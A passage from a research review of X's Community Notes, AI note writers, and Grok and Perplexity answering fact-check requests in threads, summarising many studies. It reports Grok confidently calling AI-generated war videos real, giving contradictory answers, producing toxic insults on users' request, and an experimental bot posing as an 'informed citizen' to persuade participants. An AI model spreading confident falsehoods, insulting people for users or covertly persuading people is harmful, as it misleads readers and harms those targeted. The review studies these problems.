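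AI writers could help most here, because the Community Writer is often the first to propose a note. If AI notes worked as well as human ones, moving a note from the second group in the table to the first would double its effect on total reposts. Miller and colleagues report how often people see AI-written notes, but not whether those people then repost less. The next step is to run Slaughter's analysis separately on posts whose only note came from an AI writer.

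### Who stops sharing

A note doesn't hide the post. Slaughter and colleagues found that after a note appeared, views fell by only 13.5 percent, while likes fell by 44.1 percent. Chuai's team points out that X's published ranking code doesn't demote posts with notes, so the fall in reposts must begin with people's own choices. Fewer likes and reposts may then lead X's software to show the post less.

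Notes reduce reposts more among strangers than among an author's regular audience. In a sample of posts whose reposters Chuai and colleagues could identify, notes cut reposts by 68.2 percent among people who had never interacted with the author and by 58.6 percent among people who had. Slaughter's team saw a similar pattern in the chains of reposts, which became shorter than those of unnoted posts that had grown by the same amount. A note therefore does less to limit the spread of a post by a politician with devoted followers than one by an obscure account that has suddenly gone viral.

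Reposts fell almost equally across political camps, by 62.5 percent among left-leaning users and 62.6 percent among right-leaning ones. People who often saw misinformation responded as much as people who rarely did. Notes were somewhat less effective on posts about politics or health. Slaughter and colleagues had expected notes to work less well on right-leaning posts, because Republicans are less likely to rate notes as helpful, but reposts fell by 55.1 percent on right-leaning posts and 41.8 percent on left-leaning ones.

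### Authors who delete their posts

Some authors delete their post after a note is shown on it. X's data don't show when an author deleted a post, so Chuai and colleagues compared posts whose notes scored just above the 0.40 display threshold with posts whose notes scored just below it. These notes are about equally good, so a sudden jump in deletions at the threshold is probably caused by showing the note.

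The odds of deletion, meaning the ratio of deleted posts to surviving ones, were 94.3 percent higher just above the line for showing a note. Even so, only 17.3 percent of posts with a shown note had been deleted in the preprint's data, against 9.8 percent of posts without one. There was no such jump in suspended or private accounts, which suggests that the authors removed the posts themselves.

Deleting a noted post does not indicate that an account has changed its habits. Corrected accounts posted as much after their first note as before it, and Chuai and colleagues found no change after later notes either. This is discouraging because the 35.9 percent of corrected accounts with more than one noted post received 76.2 percent of the corrections.

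### Angrier replies

Replies to a post express more anger after a note appears than before. Chuai, Lenzini and colleagues (2024), in *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts*, collected 2.2 million direct replies to 1,841 noted posts from the programme's first months. A language model estimated the probability that each reply expressed anger, disgust and other emotions. The researchers defined moral outrage as the anger score multiplied by the disgust score, so a reply scores high only if it expresses both.

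They then compared replies in the 16 hours before and after the note appeared, allowing for the age of the post and its own emotional tone. Replies had been emotionally stable until then, so a sudden change is likely to come from the note:

| Average score in replies (0 to 1) | Before the note | After the note | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | 0.521 | 0.559 | +7.3% |
| Anger | 0.154 | 0.174 | +13.2% |
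| Disgust | 0.090 | 0.094 | +4.7% |
| Moral outrage | 0.019 | 0.023 | +16.0% |

The 16 percent rise starts from a very low level, so the absolute increase is small. The change in anger amounts to roughly two more angry replies in every hundred. A separate program designed to detect online outrage gave the same result.

Total outrage in replies may even fall after a note. Slaughter and colleagues, who studied an overlapping period, found that replies fell by 21.9 percent after a note. If 100 replies become 78 and each contains 16 percent more outrage on average, the total falls by about 9 percent. This is only a rough estimate because the samples differ, and it wouldn't hold for the very late notes that brought in extra replies.

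The anger seems aimed at the post or its author. Only 0.6 percent of replies after the note mentioned Community Notes. The researchers read the most outraged reply under each of 100 posts, and all 100 attacked the post or its author. "Stupid", "fake" and "dumb" were the most common adjectives in outraged replies.

Chuai and colleagues suggest that outrage may push authors to delete false posts and make others think twice, but may also make people defensive and deepen political hostility. The study can't settle which effect is larger, because it doesn't show which political side the angry people were on. If a Democrat's false post drew anger mainly from other Democrats, they would be enforcing their own party's standards, but if the anger came from Republicans, the note would have given them something to use in an existing fight. Outrage also rose under non-political posts, so party conflict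 can't be the whole explanation.

The note may also have changed who replied. A visible correction gives people who want to mock the author a better opportunity, while supporters may prefer to stay quiet. Replies would then become angrier on average even if no individual became angrier.

### Why readers trust notes

Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, half of them misleading. One group saw only the posts. For the other groups, each misleading post carried a flag saying that expert fact-checkers had found it misleading, a similar flag citing community fact-checkers, or a real Community Note explaining what was wrong.

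On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.59 for the expert flag, 0.57 for the community flag and 0.63 for the note. Replacing an expert flag with a note raised trust by 4.8 percentage points in a model that accounted for differences between participants and posts. Because the community flag was trusted slightly less than the expert one, Drolsbach and colleagues conclude that people trust notes because of the explanation, not because ordinary users wrote them.

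The experiment did not include explanations from experts, which would have tested this most directly. Fact-checkers who explained themselves might have done as well as the volunteers, or better. X's contributors had also already rated the notes as helpful across political lines, so the notes were probably easier to accept than an average fact-check.

Notes gained trust on both sides, but more among people who already trusted fact-checks. Biden supporters gave notes a trust score of 0.68, and Trump supporters gave them 0.58. The smallest gain over an expert flag, 2.3 points, was among Trump supporters judging misleading posts that suited their own side. Notes also improved recognition of misleading posts by 11.0 points among Biden supporters and 8.1 among Trump supporters. Notes didn't backfire in either group, but the gap between the groups grew slightly.

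If the explanation matters more than who wrote it, an AI-written note could earn the same trust. But no participant was told that an AI had written a note. X shows its AI label on the rating form and on a note's detail page, so people who read a note only under the post may not know that an AI wrote it.

### Do AI writers add notes or replace people?

By May 2026 AI writers supplied half of the notes that X showed, and in June the Community Writer alone supplied 52 percent. Miller and colleagues argue that these notes add to human work rather than replace it. They compare the 28 days up to 1 September 2025, the day before the first AI writer joined, with the 28 days up to 20 September 2026. The daily number of shown notes rose by 86.0 percent between the two periods.

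People probably produced slightly fewer shown notes even as the total rose 86 percent. If the earlier level, when nearly all shown notes came from people, is 100, the later level is 186. If AI writers still produced 52 percent of the total in September, as in June, people produced about 89, a tenth fewer than a year earlier. Human output would have held steady or grown only if the AI share was about 46 percent or less. The September share may have differed from June's, but the best guess is that AI writers added almost as many notes as people had been producing.

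A small decline in human notes doesn't prove that AI writers caused it, because volunteers were already leaving. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, followed 2.75 million notes up to June 2026. Of the people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40 percent were still writing a year later. That share fell to 34 percent for those who started in the first half of 2024 and 31 percent for those who started in the second half. The share of notes that contributors rated helpful had also been falling since May 2024, more than a year before the first AI writer. Without AI, the number of human notes might have dropped just as much, or more.

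Miller and colleagues also report that 42 percent of posts with a helpful note have no human-written note, not even a proposed one. Another 30 percent have no AI note, so people and AI cover partly different posts. On most posts where an AI note appeared, no person had proposed one.

But a post may have only an AI note for two reasons. Perhaps no volunteer would have written one, in which case the AI note is a pure addition. Or a volunteer may have seen the AI note and decided not to write another. Miller and colleagues favour something close to the second explanation, that people found the AI note helpful and didn't add their own. That would be a sensible decision, but the AI note would still have displaced a human one on that post. Whether that is a loss depends on whether the volunteer writes about something else instead.

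### A few operators

Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, argues that AI writers are replacing the humans who were supposed to make up the community, and that the languages and topics the AI writers cover reflect how their operators set them up. X launched the programme to bring in a wider range of voices, but eight accounts now write half of the notes readers see. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, replied that people clearly value the AI notes and that the programme's most active volunteers have asked for new features for AI writers.

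Human authors have never contributed evenly either. Since 2024, the top 1 percent have written 36 percent of all helpful notes. But that 1 percent is more than 1,300 accounts, and eight AI accounts can't offer the same variety. If one operator changes a prompt or stops paying for a model, a language could suddenly lose much of its note coverage.

Operators have limited control over topics because the posts they see depend largely on what users flag. AI writers other than X's take 64 percent of their notes from the smallest feed. The model that selects posts for the Community Writer has more influence over topics. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite research suggesting that Community Notes already covers polarizing subjects poorly, since raters seldom agree about them. A model that learns from past successes would tend to avoid those subjects too. Although contributors can reject bad notes,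 they can't approve an AI note that was never drafted.

### What keeps volunteers writing

AI writers could also gradually drive volunteers away. If AI writes most of the notes shown under posts, fewer volunteers will have their notes published, and those who never do may give up. This depends on whether publication encourages people to continue.

Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested this by comparing newcomers whose first note scored just above 0.40, the same threshold Chuai's team used to study deletions, with those whose first note scored just below it. Scores change as ratings arrive, so some notes that ended up below the threshold had appeared for a while. The researchers therefore accounted for whether X had ever shown the note.

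Just below the publication threshold, about 69 percent of newcomers wrote a second note. The estimated effect of publication was a rise of 9.6 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5 (p = 0.14). A simpler analysis estimated a rise of 3.3 points, also too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The effect could be zero or large, so it's too early to say whether publication keeps people writing.

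Even if the estimate of 9.6 points is right, competition from AI would drive away few volunteers this way, at least at first. Suppose that 10 percent of newcomers get their first note published, and that competition halves the figure to 5 percent. The share who write a second note would fall by 5 percent of 9.6 points, or about half a point. At the top of the interval, the fall would be 1.2 points. But the test covers only the decision to write a second note. A volunteer may keep writing after one unpublished note and quit after the twentieth.

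In May 2025, an accident briefly hid all notes on X, and the number of contributors dropped to 57 percent of its usual level. Many people kept working although nobody outside the programme could see the results, perhaps because they hadn't noticed or because they enjoy arguing with other contributors. Some volunteers also write notes only to tell others in the programme that a post needs no note.

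De and colleagues found that experienced contributors have so far done most of the work on Collaborative Notes, although suggesting a change to Grok's draft is easier than writing a note from scratch and so might be expected to keep people involved. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues also cite evidence that engagement with Community Notes fell after X introduced Grok, which would make Grok a separate source of competition for volunteers' time.

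### Telling addition from displacement

X could settle much of this by keeping a random sample of posts out of the feeds that AI writers use and counting the notes that people write on them. Suppose 1,000 posts without AI writers get 60 shown notes, all by people, while another 1,000 with AI writers get 110, 45 of them by people. The AI writers would have produced 65 notes, but people would have produced 15 fewer, so the net gain would be 50. X already randomizes part of the system, since the Community Writer submits a second note from another model on a random tenth of posts.

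Such a test would miss volunteers who leave, because their notes would disappear from both sets of posts. To measure that, X would have to keep AI writers out of some languages for several months and compare how many volunteers stayed there and elsewhere. Outsiders could use X's public records to check whether volunteers wrote less after AI writers became active in their language or on their usual subjects, compared with volunteers who had little AI activity in theirs. They could also check whether people who stopped writing kept rating. About ten people still have to rate each AI-written note, so losing raters would affect those notes too.

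## Grok and Perplexity answering in X threads

Community Notes tend to take hours to appear, but a chatbot can answer on X in about a minute, and nobody checks its answer first. A user who doubts a post replies and tags the chatbot, often asking "@grok is this true?" Grok, X's own chatbot, then replies publicly, drawing on live posts and news reports. X made this free for all users in March 2025. The AI search company Perplexity runs a similar account, @AskPerplexity.

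The person who tags the bot asks for its answer, but the post's author and the other people in the thread don't. For them, the answer is closer to the unsolicited replies of the Twitter fact-checking bots, except that everyone can see that a chatbot wrote it and who tagged it.

The answers have become faster. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) measured a median wait of 2.68 minutes in spring 2025, and *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) found a median of 59 seconds in January and February 2026. But many requests get no answer. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) found that Grok responded to 62 percent of the requests in three months of data, and according to *Fact-check?*, X now reserves answers for paying subscribers when demand is high.

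Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied how people use the two bots to check facts. Their study has gone through several versions. The latest, from September 2026, covers February to September 2025, when users sent the two bots 1,555,275 requests in English to check a claim. By March 2026, tens of thousands of users were asking Grok to check something every day, according to Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*

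### Why people call Grok

Bobek and colleagues collected a random sample of Grok's replies between 7 March and 28 May 2025 and matched each with the message that had prompted it. This gave them 169,137 exchanges. Gemma 3, an LLM from Google, then sorted the calls by purpose:

| Purpose of the call | Share |
|---|---|
| Asking for information | 36.6% |
| Checking whether something is true | 17.8% |
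| Debate | 12.5% |
| Humour | 9.9% |
| Explaining or translating a post | 4.4% |
| Harassment | 0.4% |

The rest were mostly casual chat and requests for images. These shares are approximate, because Gemma's labels matched those of two research assistants only moderately well (a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance). Renault and colleagues counted only fact-check requests in English and put them at 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots. So people commonly use Grok to check facts, but most who call it want something else.

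About 80 percent of the calls were replies in existing threads. Slightly more than half were in languages other than English, and politics was the most common topic (38.0 percent).

Bobek and colleagues found that 76.8 percent of users called Grok only once, and they describe its adoption as widespread but shallow. The sample probably exaggerates the share of one-time users, because someone who called Grok many times can easily appear only once in a small sample of its replies. If the sample contained one exchange in 20, a person who had called Grok ten times, and who appeared in the sample at all, would appear exactly once 79 percent of the time. The sample may contain an even smaller fraction of exchanges than that. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) counted about 450,000 posts by Grok in four days of June 2025, more than twice as many as Bobek's team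 had from 83 days. Many of the apparent one-time users may therefore be regular users.

### Who sees the answers

In Bobek and colleagues' data, the median reply from Grok had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. The median doesn't show how many people see the few answers that appear high up under viral posts. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collected 182,707 threads from March to October 2025 in which Grok took part, and found that Grok's replies averaged 38.8 likes each, compared with 54.5 for replies by people. The paper's method may have favoured busy threads, but an average of 39 likes there and a median of zero in Bobek and colleagues' data suggest that a small share of the answers gets most of the attention.

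Migliarini and colleagues estimated that Grok's replies received 8.3 percent fewer likes and 37.5 percent fewer replies than people's replies in the same thread. They suggest that users are happy to question the bot but don't treat it as a social equal, because it has no identity or reputation of its own. A simpler explanation is that a factual answer often ends the exchange, since someone who wanted to know when a video was filmed has no reason to write back once they find out.

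Many of the questions have no factual answer. Migliarini and colleagues found that people often call on Grok to settle political arguments. In one thread, a user asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates was the most competent and credible. Grok gave Peter Obi a narrow edge, and another user replied that anyone who couldn't appreciate this was an enemy of the nation. A fact-check can't resolve a dispute like that, and a bot that picks a side may just give that side something to quote.

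### What people ask Grok to check

Wack and Warren studied how often people doubt things that are true. They took a 10 percent random sample of the replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and included a phrase such as "is this true" or "fact-check this", which gave them 47,899 requests. They dropped requests about posts that no longer existed and requests about replies, which rarely get Community Notes. This left 36,675 requests about 29,294 posts. They used Claude, an LLM, to record the verdict in each of Grok's answers.

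Grok gave a clear verdict of true or false on 19,042 of the posts and rated 51.4 percent of them true. Of all the posts it answered, it rated 40.0 percent true, 37.9 percent false and 20.0 percent mixed, and declined to judge the rest. People who ask for a check are thus about as likely to ask about a claim Grok rates true as one it rates false.

The figure depends on Grok's own verdicts, which are often wrong in breaking news. To check them, Wack and Warren gave 600 of the requests to a model from Perplexity. Where that model reached a verdict, it matched 84.2 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 percent of its "false" ones. Using Perplexity's verdicts as the standard would put the true share at 50.2 percent, so the figure doesn't depend much on which of the two bots is right. But both models search the same web, so they may make the same errors.

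Leaving out deleted posts probably raises the share of true posts, since authors are more likely to delete a post after a note corrects it. But 88.5 percent of the questioned posts were still online, and if every missing post had been false, the share of true posts would fall only to about 45 percent.

Some requests aren't sincere, because people also use "@grok is this true?" to mock someone. Claude classified 24.4 percent of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no real question. Excluding them changes the true share to 53.2 percent.

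Only 30.4 percent of Grok's answers named a source or included a link. Another 59.8 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8 percent offered no evidence. Readers who doubt an answer without a source have to look for evidence themselves. An AI writer proposing a Community Note must include a link, so readers can at least open the source and compare it with the note.

### Why a note can't confirm a post

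Contributors had written at least one Community Note on 15.6 percent of the 29,294 posts that people asked about, but a note was shown on only 3.3 percent. Notes were shown on 7.0 percent of the posts that Grok classified as false and 1.6 percent of those it classified as true.

Speed is part of the reason, but X's rules also keep a large group of notes from ever appearing. The writer of a note must classify the post as either "potentially misleading" or "not misleading". Wack and Warren examined the published scoring program and found two rules that can give a note the status it needs to appear, both of which apply only to notes that call a post misleading. The rules that reject notes apply to both kinds. A note confirming that a post is true can therefore be rejected but can't gain the status it needs to appear, however many people from both camps find it helpful. Other contributors can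 still see it while they are rating.

Contributors keep writing such notes anyway. They wrote 2,981 on posts that people had asked Grok about, more than a quarter of all notes on those posts. Raters marked these notes helpful in 60.6 percent of ratings, compared with 50.0 percent for notes calling a post misleading.

The rule goes back to March 2022, when X stopped giving confirming notes any status, saying that raters often thought the post didn't need a note. It later let them receive other statuses, but not the one that makes a note visible. Wack and Warren found little support for X's reason in the 2022 ratings. Raters gave "doesn't need a note" as a reason in 11.2 percent of unfavourable ratings of confirming notes, compared with 49.4 percent for notes calling a post misleading. X removed that option from the form for confirming notes in October 2022, which lowers the 11.2 percent somewhat.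 X's documentation says it plans to let confirming notes appear eventually.

There is a good case for allowing notes that confirm a post is accurate. They might offset the suspicion of true information that fact-checks can cause. Showing only negative notes may also mislead readers. Wack and Warren cite an experiment in which labels on some false headlines made the unlabeled ones seem more accurate. Readers on X may likewise take the lack of a note as a sign that a post is accurate, although 93 percent of the posts that Grok classified as false had no note displayed.

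The main objection to labels confirming that a post is true is that a true post can still mislead. Some of the posts that Grok classified as true carried a shown note anyway, and in 37.4 percent of those cases the note addressed framing, missing context, outdated information or side details rather than the central claim. A confirming label would give such posts undeserved credit. Wack and Warren therefore suggest testing these labels before adopting them, including whether they make readers too confident in posts that leave out important context.

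Professional fact-checkers seldom confirm claims either. Wack and Warren calculated that only 8 percent of the verdicts from 39 organisations were "true". The exception is Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions and gave a "true" verdict in 73.7 percent of cases. Fact-checkers who choose which claims to check mostly look for falsehoods, while readers ask about whatever they're unsure of.

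### How well the bots match fact-checkers

In the latest version of Renault and colleagues' study, as summarized by Wack and Warren, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok 3's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9 percent of the time, while the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3 percent of the time. The 1.4-point gap is too small to mean much with so few posts.

Grok 3's 58 percent agreement with the fact-checkers is about what another fact-checker would reach. If experts differ on about four posts in ten, no bot could match them all. The result doesn't show that Grok makes the same kinds of mistakes as fact-checkers, because the measure counts every disagreement equally. Two fact-checkers may disagree over whether an exaggerated statistic is "misleading" or "false", while a bot may mistake a film scene for news footage.

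In the February 2026 version of the study, Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6 percent of the posts that both had rated. In 13.6 percent of cases one rated the post true and the other false, and in the remaining third they differed by less. Someone who doesn't get the answer they want from one bot therefore has a fair chance of getting it from the other.

The bots also disagree with some Community Notes. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports that they rated as true 21 to 28 percent of the posts that notes had marked misleading. Some of these ratings are probably errors, but others may involve posts whose central claim is true and whose note adds missing context.

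### Each party has its own bot

Renault and colleagues found that users who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse is true for Perplexity. Both bots answer on X, so the platform's mix of parties can't explain the difference on its own. Elon Musk's ownership of Grok's maker is the obvious possible explanation, but the usage data can't show why people chose one bot over the other.

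The bots' verdicts divide less clearly along party lines than their users do. Members of both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate such posts as inaccurate. So Republicans often ask the bot they prefer and get an answer that faults their own side. If they accept that answer, choosing a bot along party lines could even narrow a factual disagreement.

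Renault and colleagues tested how people react to LLM fact-checks in a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading a fact-check made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Republicans and Democrats reacted differently when told the fact-check came from Grok, but not when told it came from Perplexity. Given who uses Grok, Republicans most likely trusted it more and Democrats less.

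Participants in the survey couldn't choose their bot, but users on X can. People who tag Grok presumably trust it to some degree, so the split over Grok may matter more for everyone else in the thread. A Democrat who sees Grok's correction under a post might dismiss it because of the name. Renault and colleagues measured beliefs about particular claims, not hostility between the parties, so their results don't show that Grok makes people dislike their opponents more. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, reported more hopeful results for AI in general, finding that AI fact-checks could do more than traditional methods to discourage Republicans from sharing false posts by other Republicans.

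### One video and 312 answers

Breaking news is hard for the bots because people ask about pictures that nobody has checked yet. In June 2025, during the Israel-Iran war, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport got more than 6.8 million views on X. The uploader said it showed Tel Aviv's airport, insisted it was real and challenged people to ask Grok. He asked Grok himself, and its answer contradicted him. Other users then tagged Grok 353 times under the post, and it answered 312 times.

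DFRLab, a research group that investigates disinformation, compared the answers. Before a Community Note appeared, 31 percent of them said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and another 3 percent said the damage was at a different airport. Some answers contradicted each other within the same minute. Several said text in the video read "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", but the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

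A person who asks once sees one confident answer and cannot tell that other people got a different one. Asking repeatedly makes the truth harder to find but helps people who want support for their view. If each answer independently had a 31 percent chance of confirming the video, someone who asked three times would have about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one confirmation, and could post a screenshot of it.

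A Community Note became visible at about 2:39 p.m., and Grok's answers began citing it within a minute. Sixty-seven answers used the note as evidence that the video was fake. Some answers still described the footage as real.

Grok sometimes drew wrong conclusions from news reports. When users asked about an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok cited CBS News, Newsweek and CNN in several answers and concluded that the video appeared authentic. The reports of Iranian strikes were accurate, but they didn't show that this video was real. A person checking footage would look for a report about the same clip, as X's Community Writer must when it compares a post with its sources.

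Grok did better on a text claim, a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. In more than 170 answers, it consistently replied that it could not verify the story. That was the right response, and it was easier to give because no picture seemed to prove anything.

Al-Monitor (2025), citing the monitoring company NewsGuard, reported that Grok and Perplexity's bot had both confirmed a false rumour during that war that China had sent military cargo planes to Tehran.

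### What tests from 2026 add

A larger war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, produced similar mistakes. ASL19, the organisation behind the Persian-language fact-checking site Factnameh, collected examples in *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* (2026). Grok misidentified footage of a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab as a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan. When users asked about an AI-generated video of missiles falling on Israel, Grok wrongly said it was real if they asked in English and that it came from Gaza if they asked in Arabic.

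Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told ASL19 that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the wording of the question, which would explain why the language matters. He recommends asking it only to describe what is visible or read out text, and avoiding "Is this real?" That is good advice, but it rules out what Indicator reports was the most common single message to the bot in its first six months on X, "@grok is this true?"

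ASL19's list of errors can't show how often Grok is wrong, because ASL19 picked the cases. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, ran a more systematic test. From February 2026, its reporters put a neutrally worded question to Grok 4, ChatGPT and three versions of Google's Gemini just before publishing a fact-check, and asked again afterwards. In five months Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, of which Grok made 26, alone or with other chatbots. Most involved images or video. Grok's answers described an AI-generated picture of Jewish charity ambulances on fire as real, and gave Tel Aviv as the location of a fire near Glasgow's main railway station.

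Full Fact listed the errors in its test but not the number of questions, so the error rate is unknown. It also chose claims it was about to debunk, which are probably harder than average. It queried the models through a programming interface, not through their apps or the Grok account on X. OpenAI objected that people don't normally use ChatGPT this way and that the questions contained links to posts instead of the pictures themselves. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its current website debunked the same claims.

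These objections matter less for Grok, since the bot on X also answers questions about other people's posts. But the bot may run on a different model with different instructions, which can affect accuracy. In the February version of their study, Renault and colleagues found that Grok models accessed through the programming interface agreed more with fact-checkers than the bot on X did. The bot may therefore make more errors than Full Fact found.

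Publishing fact-checks helped Grok answer correctly. After Full Fact's articles appeared, Grok was right about the ambulances, citing Full Fact, and about an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window. The list of later mistakes includes only two cases in which Grok repeated a false claim, one involving a fake protest video and the other a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. In a third case, it corrected one error about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but wrongly denied that he was mayor.

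Chatbots have done better in tests of older text claims. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots tested, including ChatGPT and Gemini, did surprisingly well. NewsGuard had already debunked these stories, so a chatbot that searches the web had a good chance of finding a correction. The contrast with Full Fact's first round of questions suggests that chatbots are weakest in the hours before anyone has published a fact-check.

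ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok's replies mentioned Factnameh three times on 27 February, 147 times the next day, when the war began, and 214 times the day after. By the ceasefire on 8 April, Grok had mentioned it 560 times in 17 languages, often to confirm that the footage from the Minab school was real. Some answers about the school were wrong, but many of the correct ones relied on work that human fact-checkers had done within hours of the strike.

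### Does asking Grok spare people abuse?

Correcting a stranger on X often leads to insults. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) looked at whether people can avoid this by letting Grok make the correction. Caramancion collected replies to false posts on five subjects: stolen elections, vaccines, immigrants and crime, climate change, and staged mass shootings. For each subject, he randomly drew ten corrections that people had written themselves and ten that called or quoted Grok. He then read the responses from the next 24 hours and noted whether any attacked the person who made the correction.

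Of the 50 people who had written their own correction, 36 (72 percent) received at least one personal attack, compared with none of the 50 who had used Grok. The gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but other differences between the two groups might explain it.

His Grok group included replies that merely asked the bot whether a claim was true. Someone who asks a question hasn't yet contradicted anybody, so there is less to attack. Angry users may also have replied to Grok's answer instead of the person who had called it, and an insult to Grok wouldn't count as an attack on that person. Every correction in the study also needed at least one response, which guaranteed that somebody had reacted to a person's own correction, but the only response to a call to Grok may have been the bot's answer. Some of the 50 may have escaped abuse because no human replied to them, which is plausible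 since most of Grok's answers have few readers.

Caramancion says the study can't establish cause or show why people called on Grok. A fairer test would compare people who quote Grok's finished answer with people who post the same facts in their own words, and count only threads in which another person responded. It is still reasonable to think that a bot makes a correction somewhat less heated. If public embarrassment made corrected users share lower-quality news in the 2020 Twitter experiment, a correction from Grok might embarrass them less, or it might embarrass them more because a hostile stranger asked for it.

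Grok also sometimes posts toxic replies. Migliarini and colleagues ran its replies through a program that detects toxic language, which flagged 366 of them, or 0.09 percent. In most of these cases, the user had either asked for a character who swears or used abusive language that Grok copied. Users can therefore ask Grok to insult an opponent for them, though the low figure suggests that this is rare. But X may have removed the worst replies before the researchers collected them.

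### Is Grok replacing Community Notes?

People who doubted a post used to mostly have to request a note, write one or search for themselves. Asking Grok is faster and easier. If enough people switch, volunteers may get fewer requests, and some may stop writing notes.

The number of notes fell after Grok arrived in March 2025. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used the three months before Grok's launch to predict how the programme would have developed without it. In the three months after the launch, the programme had fewer note requests, contributors, notes and ratings than predicted. Renault and colleagues also found a substantial drop in proposed notes. They suspect chatbots replace notes more than they complement them, but say their data don't prove a causal effect.

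The prediction is the weak point because the three months before the launch included Trump's return to office, an unusually busy period for political news. Suppose the number of notes rose from 100,000 to 110,000 a month over that period because of the news. A straight line would predict about 115,000 for the next month. If the number then fell back to 100,000 as the news calmed down, the method would show a loss of 13 percent, even if Grok had no effect. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues also found that the number of people writing at least one note a month had already levelled off at about 40,000 in the second half of 2024.

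Bobek and colleagues conclude instead that Grok adds early context and does not replace the notes. Of the 69,157 posts in their data on which somebody had called Grok, only 11.2 percent had a note request and 4.9 percent had a note of any kind. After allowing for popularity, topic and other differences, posts with more calls to Grok were no more or less likely to get a note that raters found helpful. When a helpful note did appear, someone had already called Grok in 85.7 percent of cases.

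Low overlap between posts with Grok answers and posts with notes doesn't show whether Grok is replacing notes. A post can end up with a Grok answer and no note because someone asked Grok instead of requesting a note, or because someone asked about a joke that would never have needed one. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to know what the same people would have done without Grok.

The comparison of posts with more and fewer calls doesn't supply this either, because every post in it had at least one call to Grok. The researchers also counted calls in a sample of Grok's replies, so a post with hundreds of calls might be recorded as having three. Such rough counts usually make an effect look smaller than it is. The researchers acknowledge that they can't determine whether Grok influences notes.

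The low number of views is evidence against one form of replacement, in which volunteers see Grok's answer and decide that a note is unnecessary. If Grok reduces the number of notes, it is more likely because people who doubt a post and get an answer within a minute have less reason to request a note. Wack and Warren's data suggest that note contributors and people who ask Grok work on the same posts at about the same time. Where contributors wrote a note, the first one came before the first question to Grok in 45.5 percent of cases.

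When demand is high, X limits Grok to paying subscribers, which offers a way to test whether Grok replaces note requests. If it does, requests from users who don't pay should rise in those hours compared with requests from subscribers. Busy news alone would tend to raise requests from both groups. The test would require X's data on who requested each note and when the limits applied.

AI note writers may make the question harder to answer from public records, because asking Grok about a post can add it to one of the lists they choose from. People who ask Grok instead of requesting a note may still help produce one, though a machine is more likely to write it.

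Grok also depends on the volunteers and fact-checkers whose work it might displace. Its answers about the airport video improved when the note appeared, and its answers about Minab drew on Factnameh. If they publish less, Grok will have fewer corrections to find, especially for pictures from breaking news, which it judges least accurately on its own. Some of what they publish is already unavailable to it. ASL19 cites a global survey in which 14.6 percent of fact-checking organisations blocked the programs AI companies use to collect web pages, and another 22.6 percent didn't know whether they did.

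## Experiments with an AI fact-checker among test readers

Several experiments have tested AI fact-checkers on recruited readers, including a survey experiment on Grok and Perplexity by Renault and colleagues. Others have varied the setting of the AI's answer, its accuracy and the side it takes.

### An accurate bot among strangers

In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) built a small mock social network with a bot that always had the right answer. Between October and December 2024, around the US presidential election, 1,265 people took part in groups of 10 to 28.

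Each participant read a political statement on immigration, inflation, fuel or overpopulation, rated how strongly they believed it on a five-point scale, and wrote a short reason. The control group then saw three other participants' answers, while the bot group saw two participants' answers and one from the bot. Everyone rated the statement again, then saw six answers and chose three of their authors to follow. Those authors were more likely to appear in the next round. The experiment had three rounds, with two false statements and one true one.

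The bot ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI. The researchers' software gave it the correct answer for each statement, so it did not have to check them itself. The software also used each participant's demographic details and personality scores to predict which news outlets they preferred and whether credible sources, empathy or evidence would persuade them best. The bot drew on more than 70,000 news articles and wrote up to four sentences in the first person, under instructions to argue as "an informed citizen". It appeared as another numbered player. Participants knew that a bot might be present, and 51 percent of the bot group said afterwards that they felt they had been interacting with one, compared with 22 percent of the control group.

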